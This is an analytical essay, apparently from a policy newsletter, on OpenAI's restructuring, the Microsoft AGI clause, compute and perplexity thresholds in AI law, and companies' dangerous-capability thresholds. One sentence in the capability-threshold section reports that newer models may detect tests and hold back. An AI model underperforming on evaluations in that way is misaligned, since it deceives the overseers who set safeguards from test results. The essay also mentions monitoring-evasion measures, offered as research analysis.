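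Suppose OpenAI eventually pays out a fixed total, and under the old structure everyone shares it in proportion to their targets until all the targets are met. The nonprofit would get 2.2% of the money paid out until then and all the money paid out afterward.

| Total OpenAI pays out | Nonprofit's share with caps at their 2023 level ($ billion) | Nonprofit's share with caps after ten 20% increases ($ billion) | Foundation's share with 26% of the stock ($ billion) |
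|---|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | 4 | 4 | 52 |
| $500 billion | 231 | 11 | 130 |
| $1 trillion | 731 | 22 | 260 |
| $5 trillion | 4,731 | 3,335 | 1,300 |

With the caps at their 2023 level, the nonprofit would have done better under the old structure if OpenAI paid out more than about $363 billion. After ten increases in the caps, that threshold would have been about $2.25 trillion. The comparison assumes that all the targets grow at the same rate and that OpenAI pays nothing early. It leaves out inflation adjustments, dilution and the warrant. It also leaves out investors who arrived after 2023. They would have been paid up to their targets before the nonprofit received any surplus, which would have made the old structure less valuable to it.

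The exchange therefore looks good for the Foundation if OpenAI becomes a very large company, and bad if it becomes far larger than that, which is the outcome the cap was designed for. But the 20% rule had already removed much of the cap's benefit. Critics who compare the new stake with the 2019 promise are right about what the public lost, but OpenAI gave up part of it two years before the restructuring.

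Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who calls the restructuring the greatest theft in human history, argues that control of the company was worth 20% to 40% of its value. If so, the 26% stake may compensate the Foundation for little more than the loss of control. This argument depends on the Foundation having given up control, and formally it kept much of it. Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen considers that control "illusory", and told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. Nearly all of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, which adds to the doubt about its control.

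### Who had to agree

The parties to a contract can usually change it if they all agree. The cap was an arrangement between the nonprofit, which owned the surplus, and the investors and employees, whose returns it limited. Removing the cap gave investors a chance at larger returns, so they had little reason to object. Only the nonprofit gave up the surplus, and its board approved the terms unanimously, with advice from independent financial advisers.

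Under OpenAI's 2019 contracts, everyone who bought a stake accepted that the company might never make a profit and that its charter took priority over their returns. These terms protected the nonprofit from investors who wanted more than their share, but they couldn't protect the public if the nonprofit decided to trade its surplus away. OpenAI also warned at the time that "we may update our implementation as the world changes".

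Microsoft had the power to block the restructuring. In return for its consent it received, besides its shares, longer rights to OpenAI's technology and a commitment from OpenAI to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

The attorneys general were the other possible obstacle. Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", and her office hired an independent financial adviser. California's agreement relies on OpenAI's representation that the terms were financially "fair or reasonable" to the nonprofit, but does not estimate what the surplus was worth.

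Investors had attached a financial penalty to keeping OpenAI's old structure, and no contract imposed a comparable penalty for removing the profit cap. *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control*, an earlier post in Obsolete, describes reports that investors in the last two funding rounds could reclaim $26.6 billion if OpenAI missed its restructuring deadlines. The Information reported in May 2025 that OpenAI expected its plans to satisfy its commitments to the investors Thrive Capital and SoftBank, and that removing the caps made a stock market listing possible again. OpenAI confidentially filed for a listing in June 2026 (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*).

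### Putting a number on AGI

The agreements between Microsoft and OpenAI needed a threshold for AGI because in 2019 OpenAI offered Microsoft a licence only to technology that fell short of it. A great deal of money therefore depended on when AGI arrived. The charter's definition was too vague to settle this, because people can disagree about whether a system outperforms humans at "most" valuable work. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI alone could decide whether AGI had arrived, and that Microsoft worried it would declare AGI early to escape the deal.

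A 2023 agreement replaced this judgement with a profit threshold. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes a report by The Information that AGI would count as achieved only once OpenAI had systems able to generate about $100 billion, the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, including Microsoft.

Profit is a poor proxy for general intelligence. A system that could do almost any job might earn little if OpenAI gave it away or rivals sold something similar, while a much narrower product could earn $100 billion if enough people bought it. The test also concerned the ability to generate profits, so somebody would have had to forecast them, using the kind of judgement the number was supposed to replace. The threshold makes more sense as a commercial term, because Microsoft would keep its rights until OpenAI was able to pay it in full.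 If the figure followed the rising caps, it would also have increased each year, reaching about $249 billion after five increases.

In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent expert panel would now have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (OpenAI, 2025). This dealt with Microsoft's fear of an early declaration, but the panel could act only if OpenAI chose to make one. A declaration also mattered much less than before, because Microsoft's rights to models and products would last through 2032 whether or not AGI had arrived. Verification would still end OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft. It would also end Microsoft's access to confidential research methods, which would otherwise expire in 2030.

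The agreement also let Microsoft pursue AGI by itself, which it previously could not do until 2030, according to The Decoder, another technology news site. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology for this before AGI was declared, its models would be subject to compute thresholds. OpenAI said only that these were "significantly larger" than the systems used to train the leading models of the time. The thresholds restrained a competitor, and the announcement did not connect them with safety. Training runs can quickly reach even a generous limit of this kind. If the limit were ten times the size of today's largest run, and the largest runs grew fourfold each year, they would reach it in about 20 months.

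In April 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI stopped tying OpenAI's revenue-share payments to AGI. Under the terms published by Microsoft (2026), OpenAI will keep paying the same percentage of its revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", but only up to a maximum total. Willison concludes that the AGI clause is no longer in effect. Microsoft's summary omits the compute thresholds, so it is unclear whether they still apply.

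*OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* puts the share of revenue that OpenAI pays Microsoft at 20%. Business Chief's *OpenAI Caps Microsoft Revenue Share at US$38bn* cites a report by The Information that these payments are capped at $38 billion, and that the cap could save OpenAI an estimated $97 billion through 2030. At 20%, OpenAI would reach the cap after $190 billion of revenue. If the estimated saving covers the same payments, it implies total revenue of about $675 billion, so OpenAI would reach the cap well before the agreement ends. The savings belong to the company and its shareholders, unlike the surplus above the 2019 profit cap, which belonged to a charity.

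The new terms should be much easier to enforce, because a court can check a date and a dollar total without deciding what counts as intelligence. But the old distinction between AGI and earlier technology had a public purpose as well as a commercial one. Altman told the U.S. Senate in 2023 that AGI technologies were "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern". Not For Private Gain points out that the Foundation no longer has that right and must rely on its powers over safety decisions and director appointments.

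## What do limits based on training compute measure?

Legislators have to publish their compute thresholds, whereas OpenAI and Microsoft never published the ones in their contract. Anyone who knows a model's size and how much text it was trained on can estimate whether it exceeds a legal threshold.

### Counting the operations

The usual estimate is a single multiplication:

training compute in FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

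Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the words and word fragments that make up the training text. For each token, the computer multiplies every parameter by an input and adds the result to a running total, which takes two operations per parameter. It then works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about four more.

A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens would therefore need 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) operations, or 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, from 2024, was about this size. The total is above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP and below California's threshold of 10²⁶.

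Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only the parameters used. If the model above used 40 billion parameters for each token, its training would take 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below both thresholds.

An annex to the European Commission's (2025) guidelines on the AI Act covers both this kind of estimate and one based on hardware. For example, a developer might run 16,000 chips for 65 days. If each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second and averages 40% of that, the total is again about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. An auditor who doubts the figures for parameters and tokens can therefore check them against the company's records of chip use.

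### The legal cut-offs

| Law | Compute line | Revenue line | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP for presumed systemic risk | None | In force |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ FLOP for reporting to the government | None | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP for a "frontier model" | $500 million a year for a "large" developer | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | 10²⁶ FLOP for a "frontier model" | $500 million a year for a "large" developer | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

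President Biden issued the executive order in 2023, and President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, but California and New York have both adopted the same threshold of 10²⁶. According to the law firm Davis Polk, both states add the compute used for any later fine-tuning (further training that adapts an existing model) to the original total.

The EU also counts cumulative training compute. PPC Land, a trade news site, reports that a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of when a model reaches 10²⁵ FLOP or the provider expects it to. Reaching the threshold creates only a presumption of systemic risk. A provider can argue that its model poses no such risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold that does. These exceptions address some of the errors that come with any fixed cut-off, but they require someone to judge each case.

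A separate threshold applies to companies that modify another company's model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they take on a provider's obligations only if the modification uses more than one-third as much compute as training the original model did. For the 400-billion-parameter model, that would be 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or another 5 trillion tokens of training. Fine-tuning it on a billion tokens would use 1/15,000 of the original compute.

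Slaughter and May, another law firm, describes a fallback for companies that cannot find out or estimate the original model's training compute. If the original model is above the systemic-risk line, their threshold is a third of that line, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A company using this fallback to adapt the model described above would reach its threshold with about a quarter as much compute as a company that knew the true figure.

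The one-third rule exempts thousands of businesses that make small changes to a model, but a small change can greatly affect its safety. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with less than $200 of compute. A company that did the same would fall far below the one-third threshold.

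### Why the states added revenue

A compute threshold alone applies to any developer that crosses it, including a university or a start-up. At the chip speed assumed above, 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours, which would cost about $140 million at $2 an hour. Few small organisations can afford that today. But if the price of computing halves every two and a half years, the same training run will cost $35 million in five years, and the threshold will start to apply to much smaller developers. Adding a revenue test limits the most expensive duties to companies that can pay for compliance staff and outside reviews.

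New York first used a spending test to identify large developers. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the original RAISE Act counted a company as a large developer if it had spent more than $100 million on compute in total and more than $5 million on compute for at least one frontier model. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025, she wrote that it lacked "adequate specificity". Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that she signed amendments in March 2026 that aligned it with California's law.

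Revenue is easier to establish than spending on compute, because companies already report it in their accounts, but it is a worse measure of how much AI development a company does. A laboratory with $3 billion from investors and no product could train several models above 10²⁶ FLOP without any revenue. It would have been a large developer under New York's original test, but under the amended act it will be a frontier developer with lighter duties, at least until it has a product. The revenue test counts affiliates' revenue, so a large company cannot avoid it by moving its AI work into a subsidiary.

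The New York and California laws still differ slightly. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that New York exempts accredited universities doing academic research and California does not.

### Anthropic's fourfold trigger

AI companies have used compute to decide when to run safety tests. Testing a model for dangerous abilities takes skilled people weeks, so a developer needs a quick way to tell when its last results are out of date. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, called for new tests each time effective compute grew fourfold, and at least every three months.

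Effective compute takes better algorithms into account as well as raw compute. If a company doubles its raw compute and its new methods need only half as much compute for the same performance, its effective compute rises fourfold. A trigger set at a fourfold increase in raw compute would not have been reached, because raw compute only doubled.

But effective compute is harder to measure than raw compute, because someone has to estimate how much compute the new methods save. It also may not rise when a model improves. In June 2024 Anthropic reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more capable than its previous best model but had not reached the fourfold trigger, though the company tested it anyway.

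Anthropic revised the rule that October. It still required a full assessment when effective compute quadrupled, but now also required one after six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. The added condition covered progress that the compute threshold could miss. In February 2026, the third version of the policy introduced Risk Reports every three to six months, on a schedule based on time rather than compute.

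The fourfold trigger determined only when Anthropic would test its models for danger, while its response to the results depended on capability thresholds. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, finds such thresholds in most companies' frameworks. Losing the trigger therefore did less damage than losing a threshold for safeguards would have, provided that Anthropic keeps testing often enough.

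### Why compute is an imperfect guide to capability

Toh and Jain argue that a compute line should serve as "a floor, not a ceiling" because algorithms keep improving. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every year, matching a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today will take about 1.25 × 10²⁵ in three years, which is far below California's line and only just above the EU's.

Distillation, or training a small model on the output of a larger one, can have a similar effect much sooner. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens takes 4.8 × 10²² FLOP. If a 400-billion-parameter model generates that text, at two operations per parameter per token, this adds 8 × 10²³ FLOP. The EU counts computation spent on artificial training text, but the total is still less than a tenth of its systemic-risk threshold, so the small model stays below the threshold unless the larger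 model's own training also counts.

New York's original RAISE Act covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million in compute, while California's law had no such provision, according to the legal news service JD Supra. New York's amended definition uses only the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, so the state gave up some of its coverage of distilled models to match California.

Post-training, the work developers do on a model after pretraining, has also weakened the connection between training compute and capability. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and software rewards successful attempts. The laws count the operations used in post-training, but these can add far more capability per FLOP than pretraining does. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that the best score on its index of AI capabilities rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as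 before. The change roughly coincided with the rise of reinforcement learning and of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.

Reasoning models also use more compute to answer each question. If a model writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning where an older one would have answered in 100, it does about 100 times as much arithmetic. None of this counts as training compute. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that lawmakers were relying on the assumption that more pretraining was the way to more capable AI, just as companies were turning to reasoning at run time.

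Caputo also cited growing evidence that pretraining "may be hitting a wall". OpenAI's figures have since supported that description for 2023 to 2025, but not for 2026. Mowshowitz, in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), points out that the company's pretraining results barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. They began improving again with GPT-5.3 and had improved greatly by GPT-6.2. A law based on pretraining compute would have missed most of OpenAI's progress in the first period. It might have tracked progress better in the second, depending on how much of the improvement came from extra compute rather than better methods.

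### The case for counting compute

A developer has to reserve chips and power before it starts training a model, so it knows roughly how much compute the training will use and can notify a regulator or its own safety staff in advance. Tests for dangerous abilities come later, when the model already exists and could be stolen or misused.

Compute is also easy for developers to count. PPC Land quotes the Commission calling it "straightforward for providers to estimate". A Commission spokesperson made the same point to The Stack, a technology news site, about the lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP that helps to define a general-purpose model. Figures in The Stack's article suggest that outsiders find this harder. Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above that threshold and another 126 that might be, so it was unsure about more than a third of the candidates. Developers often keep secret the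 parameter and token counts that outsiders need for an estimate.

Limits based on training compute also exempt most small developers. OpenAI has argued that start-ups should be exempt from safety requirements. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, its head of global affairs, Lehane (2026), proposes applying the requirements to a "handful of well-resourced laboratories", but basing them on capability rather than compute. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, reviewed OpenAI's blueprint for such a law and found that it specified measurement methods and threshold definitions much less fully than the parts overriding state law. A legislature that wanted to replace its compute limit would therefore still need a workable alternative.

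These advantages are strongest when the threshold is only a first filter, as Koessler and colleagues recommend. Dangerous abilities are likely to appear first in very large models and reach smaller ones later, once algorithms improve and developers can distil the larger models. A compute threshold can give regulators early warning of such an ability even if it cannot stop the ability from spreading. The main harm from a false alarm is an unnecessary assessment, whereas a ban above the same threshold could block a harmless model.

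Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would use compute to limit companies instead of models. They propose that each company regularly disclose how it divides its compute and that an independent auditor check the figures. The companies would then cap the share they use to make AI more capable. In one of the paper's illustrations, a company cuts that share from 64% to 19% and uses most of the freed chips to serve customers.

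Unlike OpenAI's 20% pledge, which set a minimum for safety research, this cap would limit capabilities research. It would cover reinforcement learning and small experiments as well as large training runs, so a company couldn't avoid it by shifting work among them. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. That estimate depends on a forecast of AI progress that nobody can yet check. The auditors would also have to decide which research counts as capabilities work, and companies would have a strong incentive to label it as something else.

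### Perplexity as a shared measure

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist suggested measuring the result of pretraining instead of the arithmetic that went into it. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that has not yet had any post-training reads a passage it has never seen and assigns a probability to each possible next token. If the tokens that actually come next had probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

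log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

Researchers also call the natural logarithm of perplexity the loss. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one-half would have a loss of 0.69, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. Perplexity cannot fall below 1, so the scores below 0.8 that news reports call perplexity are actually its logarithm.

overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main figures. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms per token, the typical probability of the correct token rose from 37% to 47% between the first and last of these models. OpenAI expects "further transformative capabilities" at about 0.68 to 0.7, where the typical probability would be close to 50%.

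Unlike training compute, perplexity reflects improvements in algorithms, which lower it even if the number of operations stays the same. A METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz considered it a much better measure than compute alone for that reason. Perplexity also falls gradually during pretraining, so a developer could monitor it and stop training as it approached a limit.

Pachocki proposes "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would promise not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone, and further limits would follow. His example of such a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

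The proposal has a purpose and a proxy, but Stanciuc (2026) notes in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be or when it should begin. The range of 0.68 to 0.7 is a forecast of new abilities, and Pachocki did not propose it as the limit. He also did not specify the "other measurements".

OpenAI returned to the subject eight days later in *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that the first check would concern how well people can monitor a model, but that OpenAI had not specified the cut-off or the evidence needed to pass. It is also unclear who would review that evidence or who could order a pause.

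### Objections to a perplexity limit

Companies split text into tokens differently, which affects the score. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 1,300. If one divides the passage into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,700, their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.76. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so an unadjusted limit would make Anthropic's models look closer to it than they are. OpenAI staff replied that this was easy to correct, and they are right. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens removes the difference, but the companies would also have to agree on a common set of test passages.

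Anthropic raised a more serious objection. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published the company's loss curve and explained that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the article, lists some of Anthropic's evidence, which uses an index of overall capability.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
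|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | About the same for all three Sonnet models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | About the same | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | About the same | 140 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI's o1 scored 15.5 points higher than GPT-4o, although the two models had the same loss. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four OpenAI models but scored 12 points below o3. A perplexity limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

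Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* offers evidence of how much progress would continue under such a limit. Ivanov studied 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, and estimated how their scores on Epoch AI's capability index depended on release date and on perplexity, adjusted for differences in tokens. Among models with the same perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models overall improved by 13.3 points a year, so about 52% of that pace came without any improvement in perplexity (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%).

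If the leading companies' private models behave the same way, a perplexity limit would at most halve the speed of progress. The effect could be smaller, because companies that could no longer improve their pretraining would put more effort into post-training. This is one of Kaplan's objections, and he argues that the shift towards reinforcement learning could itself be more dangerous.

Developers can also manipulate perplexity. Kaplan notes that choices about training and the format of the test can change the score. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity because it gives zero probability to some tokens that occur, yet could be as capable as any other model. A developer trying to stay within a limit would want its score to look worse, and making a model slightly worse at predicting text is much easier than making it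 better.

Anthropic plans to share data with OpenAI. Kaplan would still use loss, but he would combine it with measures of a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These measures are closer to the dangers that worry both companies, but none has an agreed unit like the FLOP.

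## How do companies define dangerous capability precisely enough to test?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind rely mainly on capability thresholds to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. To apply one, a company has to choose tests and decide what result would be worrying.

### From a value to a test score

To define dangerous capability in biological weapons, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) starts with the harm the company wants to prevent. OpenAI calls this "severe harm", and defines it as an outcome that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or does economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

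The next step is a threat model, which describes who might cause the harm and how. OpenAI has two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. At the High level, it is concerned that terrorists without government backing could attack more often with known biological or chemical agents.

The capability threshold describes what a model would have to do to make such attacks more likely. A model reaches High if it gives novices (people with a basic relevant technical background) "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create a known threat. "Counterfactual" means that OpenAI compares the model's help with what those people could have done with the tools available in 2021.

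OpenAI also needs tests that approximate this threshold. Specialists wrote questions for OpenAI about each stage of an attack, including how to solve problems in the laboratory. For the automated tests, OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" in advance, which are scores that suggest a model may have reached the level. It can then commission slower studies, such as laboratory trials or attempts by experts to get dangerous help from the model.

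Finally, before it releases a High model, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. These might include training the model to refuse, monitoring its users, or restricting who can use it. OpenAI also plans to set a minimum level of effectiveness for each safeguard. If a model reaches Critical, the company must halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

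The definition of severe harm and the test scores both use numbers, but the link between them depends on the word "meaningful", and no published calculation connects thousands of deaths to a particular score. The framework doesn't list the indicative scores. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary from AI Lab Watch, a project that monitors AI companies' safety practices, points out that the framework gives no details of the capability tests. Even a score above the indicative level doesn't alone determine OpenAI's decision, which "also reflects holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".

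### A pass mark in practice

Anthropic has used a numeric threshold in its "uplift trials", in which some participants write a biological protocol with a model's help, others write one without it, and experts score the results. Anthropic set the threshold in advance at 2, meaning that participants with the model score twice as high as those without it. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports a ratio of 1.82 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 for Claude Opus 4.5, which was released six months later.

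If the unaided group had averaged 30 points, the group using Opus 4.5 would have averaged 59.1, which is 0.9 short of the 60 needed for a ratio of 2. The trials were small and the published ratios had no margins of error, so a gap that size could easily be chance. Anthropic judged the next model, Opus 4.6, slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. Anterola and colleagues warn that this may not show a real decline in ability, since newer models increasingly detect tests and may hold back.

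A ratio is also a poor measure of the size of the danger. Suppose an attack has five stages and an untrained group has a 10% chance of completing each one, given that it completed those before. Its overall chance of success is one in 100,000. A model that raised the chance at the first stage to 90% would make the group nine times as likely to succeed, but that chance would still be nine in 100,000.

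According to Anterola and colleagues, AI helps most with the stages that depend on information and much less with those that need materials or practical skill. The best models score about 52% on a test of practical virology knowledge, compared with about 22% for human experts, yet their measured help with the whole process remains low. Anterola and colleagues therefore treat expert-level scores on such tests as necessary but not sufficient for concern. They also warn that laboratory automation is weakening the practical barriers, so developers can't assume they will last.

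### The current thresholds compared

| Company and date of text | Known biological or chemical weapons | New or more dangerous weapons | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Significant help for people with basic technical training, such as a science degree | Stands in for a world-leading specialist whom a well-funded team would otherwise need | No threshold |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | High: meaningful help for novices | Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the work without people | High: removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected systems unaided |
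| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Help for groups with low to medium resources that adds expected harm "at severe scale" | No separate threshold | Help with high-impact attacks that adds expected harm "at severe scale" |

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. In April 2026 it added another type, Tracked Capability Levels, in some areas of risk, according to an update to Google DeepMind (2025). OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is the oldest of the three texts and may soon change. Constantin (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising it after the Hugging Face breach. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document that covers its legal duties and keeps the framework as the basis for its approach.

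The three companies describe the lower biological threshold in similar terms but may apply it differently, because none of them specifies in its threshold how much help is "significant" or "meaningful". If a model raised a novice's chance of success from 1% to 2%, one company could call that a doubling and another an increase of one percentage point.

Anthropic ran into this problem with an earlier version of its upper threshold, which also referred to significant help. In April 2026 it acknowledged that, read literally, "many models already" met that description. The replacement in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes a team that might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes. The specialists whom the model would replace number perhaps in the hundreds, and the weapon could cause a catastrophe at least comparable to COVID-19. These details make the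 scenario much clearer, but they leave open how often a model would have to succeed before Anthropic considered it a substitute for such a specialist.

Whether a model meets a threshold also depends on the baseline. OpenAI compares a model with the tools of 2021, and Anthropic's upper threshold compares it with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. Fixing the year ensures that small increases are counted together across successive models. If each of five successive models made people 30% more effective than the model before it, no single increase would double their effectiveness, but together the five would multiply it by about 3.7.

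For cyberattacks, companies differ mainly in whether they have a threshold at all. Anterola and colleagues compare two models from April 2026 on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the whole attack in two of ten attempts. OpenAI classified the model as High and introduced extra safeguards. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in six of ten attempts, but Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold, so any response was at the company's discretion.

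A rule that applies when a company cannot rule out a danger takes effect earlier than one that requires proof, even if both define the danger the same way. OpenAI's Critical level for cyberattacks illustrates the difference. OpenAI first announced of its Astra model that "we cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities". After further tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded on 1 September 2026 that the model met the threshold.

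### xAI's explicit rates

xAI, the AI company founded by Elon Musk, chose much more precise criteria in its August 2025 risk management framework. To deploy a system, it required a rate of dishonest answers below one in two on a test called MASK, which measures whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. It also required the system to answer fewer than one in 20 "restricted queries", which include requests for help with biological and chemical weapons.

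Anyone with the test results could check whether a model meets these thresholds, but they are not demanding. A model that gave dishonest answers 49% of the time would pass, as would one that answered 4.9% of dangerous requests. If a malicious user rephrased a request 20 times and each version had an independent 5% chance of getting an answer, the chance of at least one answer would be 64%. Real attempts would not be independent, so the actual chance might be higher or lower.

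xAI's rates also measure something different from the thresholds in the table. They concern how a model behaves with its safeguards in place, and not what it could do without them. A model too weak to help anyone build a weapon could fail the restricted-query test by answering badly, while a very dangerous model could pass by refusing. Such a rate is useful for judging a safeguard, but it can't tell a company when it needs a stronger one.

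### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

Unlike a capability threshold, a risk threshold sets a limit on expected harm, which is the probability of an outcome multiplied by its severity. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes capabilities as sources of risk, not risks in themselves, because expected harm also depends on who can use a model. The paper, which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, notes that phrases such as "meaningful uplift" point to a real concern but lack the quantitative definition needed to enforce them consistently.

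Koessler and colleagues advised companies to base most decisions on capability because risk is hard to estimate. Suppose, for example, that a company would accept at most one additional expected death a year from biological misuse of its model. It expects five serious attempts a year, each of which would kill 10,000 people if it succeeded. The model could then raise each attempt's chance of success by at most 1/(5 × 10,000), or 0.002 percentage points. The company would have to observe about 50,000 attempts to expect one extra success.

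No experiment could measure that. But the company could use the same estimate to work out which ability would push the risk over its limit, such as reliably guiding novices through a step they usually fail, and then test for that ability. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk estimates to set capability thresholds. If new evidence suggested that attempts were twice as common, the company would know to tighten the capability threshold.

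A risk threshold needs both a severity and a probability, and OpenAI's definition of severe harm gives only the severity. It leaves open whether a one in 1,000 chance of thousands of deaths would be acceptable. The severity is also high compared with that in California's SB 53, which concerns incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. An attack that killed 500 people would be far above California's minimum but below OpenAI's.

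Google DeepMind includes risk in its capability thresholds by referring to "additional expected harm at severe scale". This usefully directs attention to consequences, but the company still needs a probability and a definition of "severe" to apply it. Anterola and colleagues point out that the same model could meet OpenAI's description of a High cyber capability without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold.

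### How outsiders graded the frameworks

In December 2025, researchers at SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, published grades for 12 companies' frameworks. Their paper, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025), scores each company on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment and governance. Each score comes with quotations from the framework and the researchers' reasoning, so readers can challenge individual scores.

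Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%. A company that combined the best practices found among the 12 companies would have scored 54%, so most could have improved a great deal by copying their competitors. That combination would have scored lowest on risk analysis, the part that covers thresholds, at 39%.

All 12 companies scored below 25% for defining their risk tolerance, the maximum risk they would accept. That includes OpenAI, despite the figures in its definition of severe harm, and xAI, despite its explicit rates. Stelling and colleagues wanted a tolerance to combine probability with severity, but found that many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions.

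The scores measure what companies wrote down, so a careful company with a short document could score badly. The researchers acknowledge that they assessed whether commitments were present, not how good they were. The benchmark, which colleagues at SaferAI helped develop, is also demanding and borrows from industries with decades of accident data. The result for risk tolerance is harder to dismiss, because a company can state how much risk it would accept without mature science, though it would need better science to show that it had stayed within that limit.

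Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, so the 34% figure does not apply to the current version. That version requires regular reports on the overall level of risk and an explanation of why the benefits justify it. But it still sets no numeric limit, and it uses "catastrophic risk" in its "plain meaning rather than adopting any specific statutory definition".

### Converting a cyber capability into dollars

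Anterola and colleagues tried to supply the missing calculation. They wanted a common minimum threshold that would let outsiders compare companies, and they used Claude Mythos Preview as their example. For each type of cyberattack, they estimated

expected yearly harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

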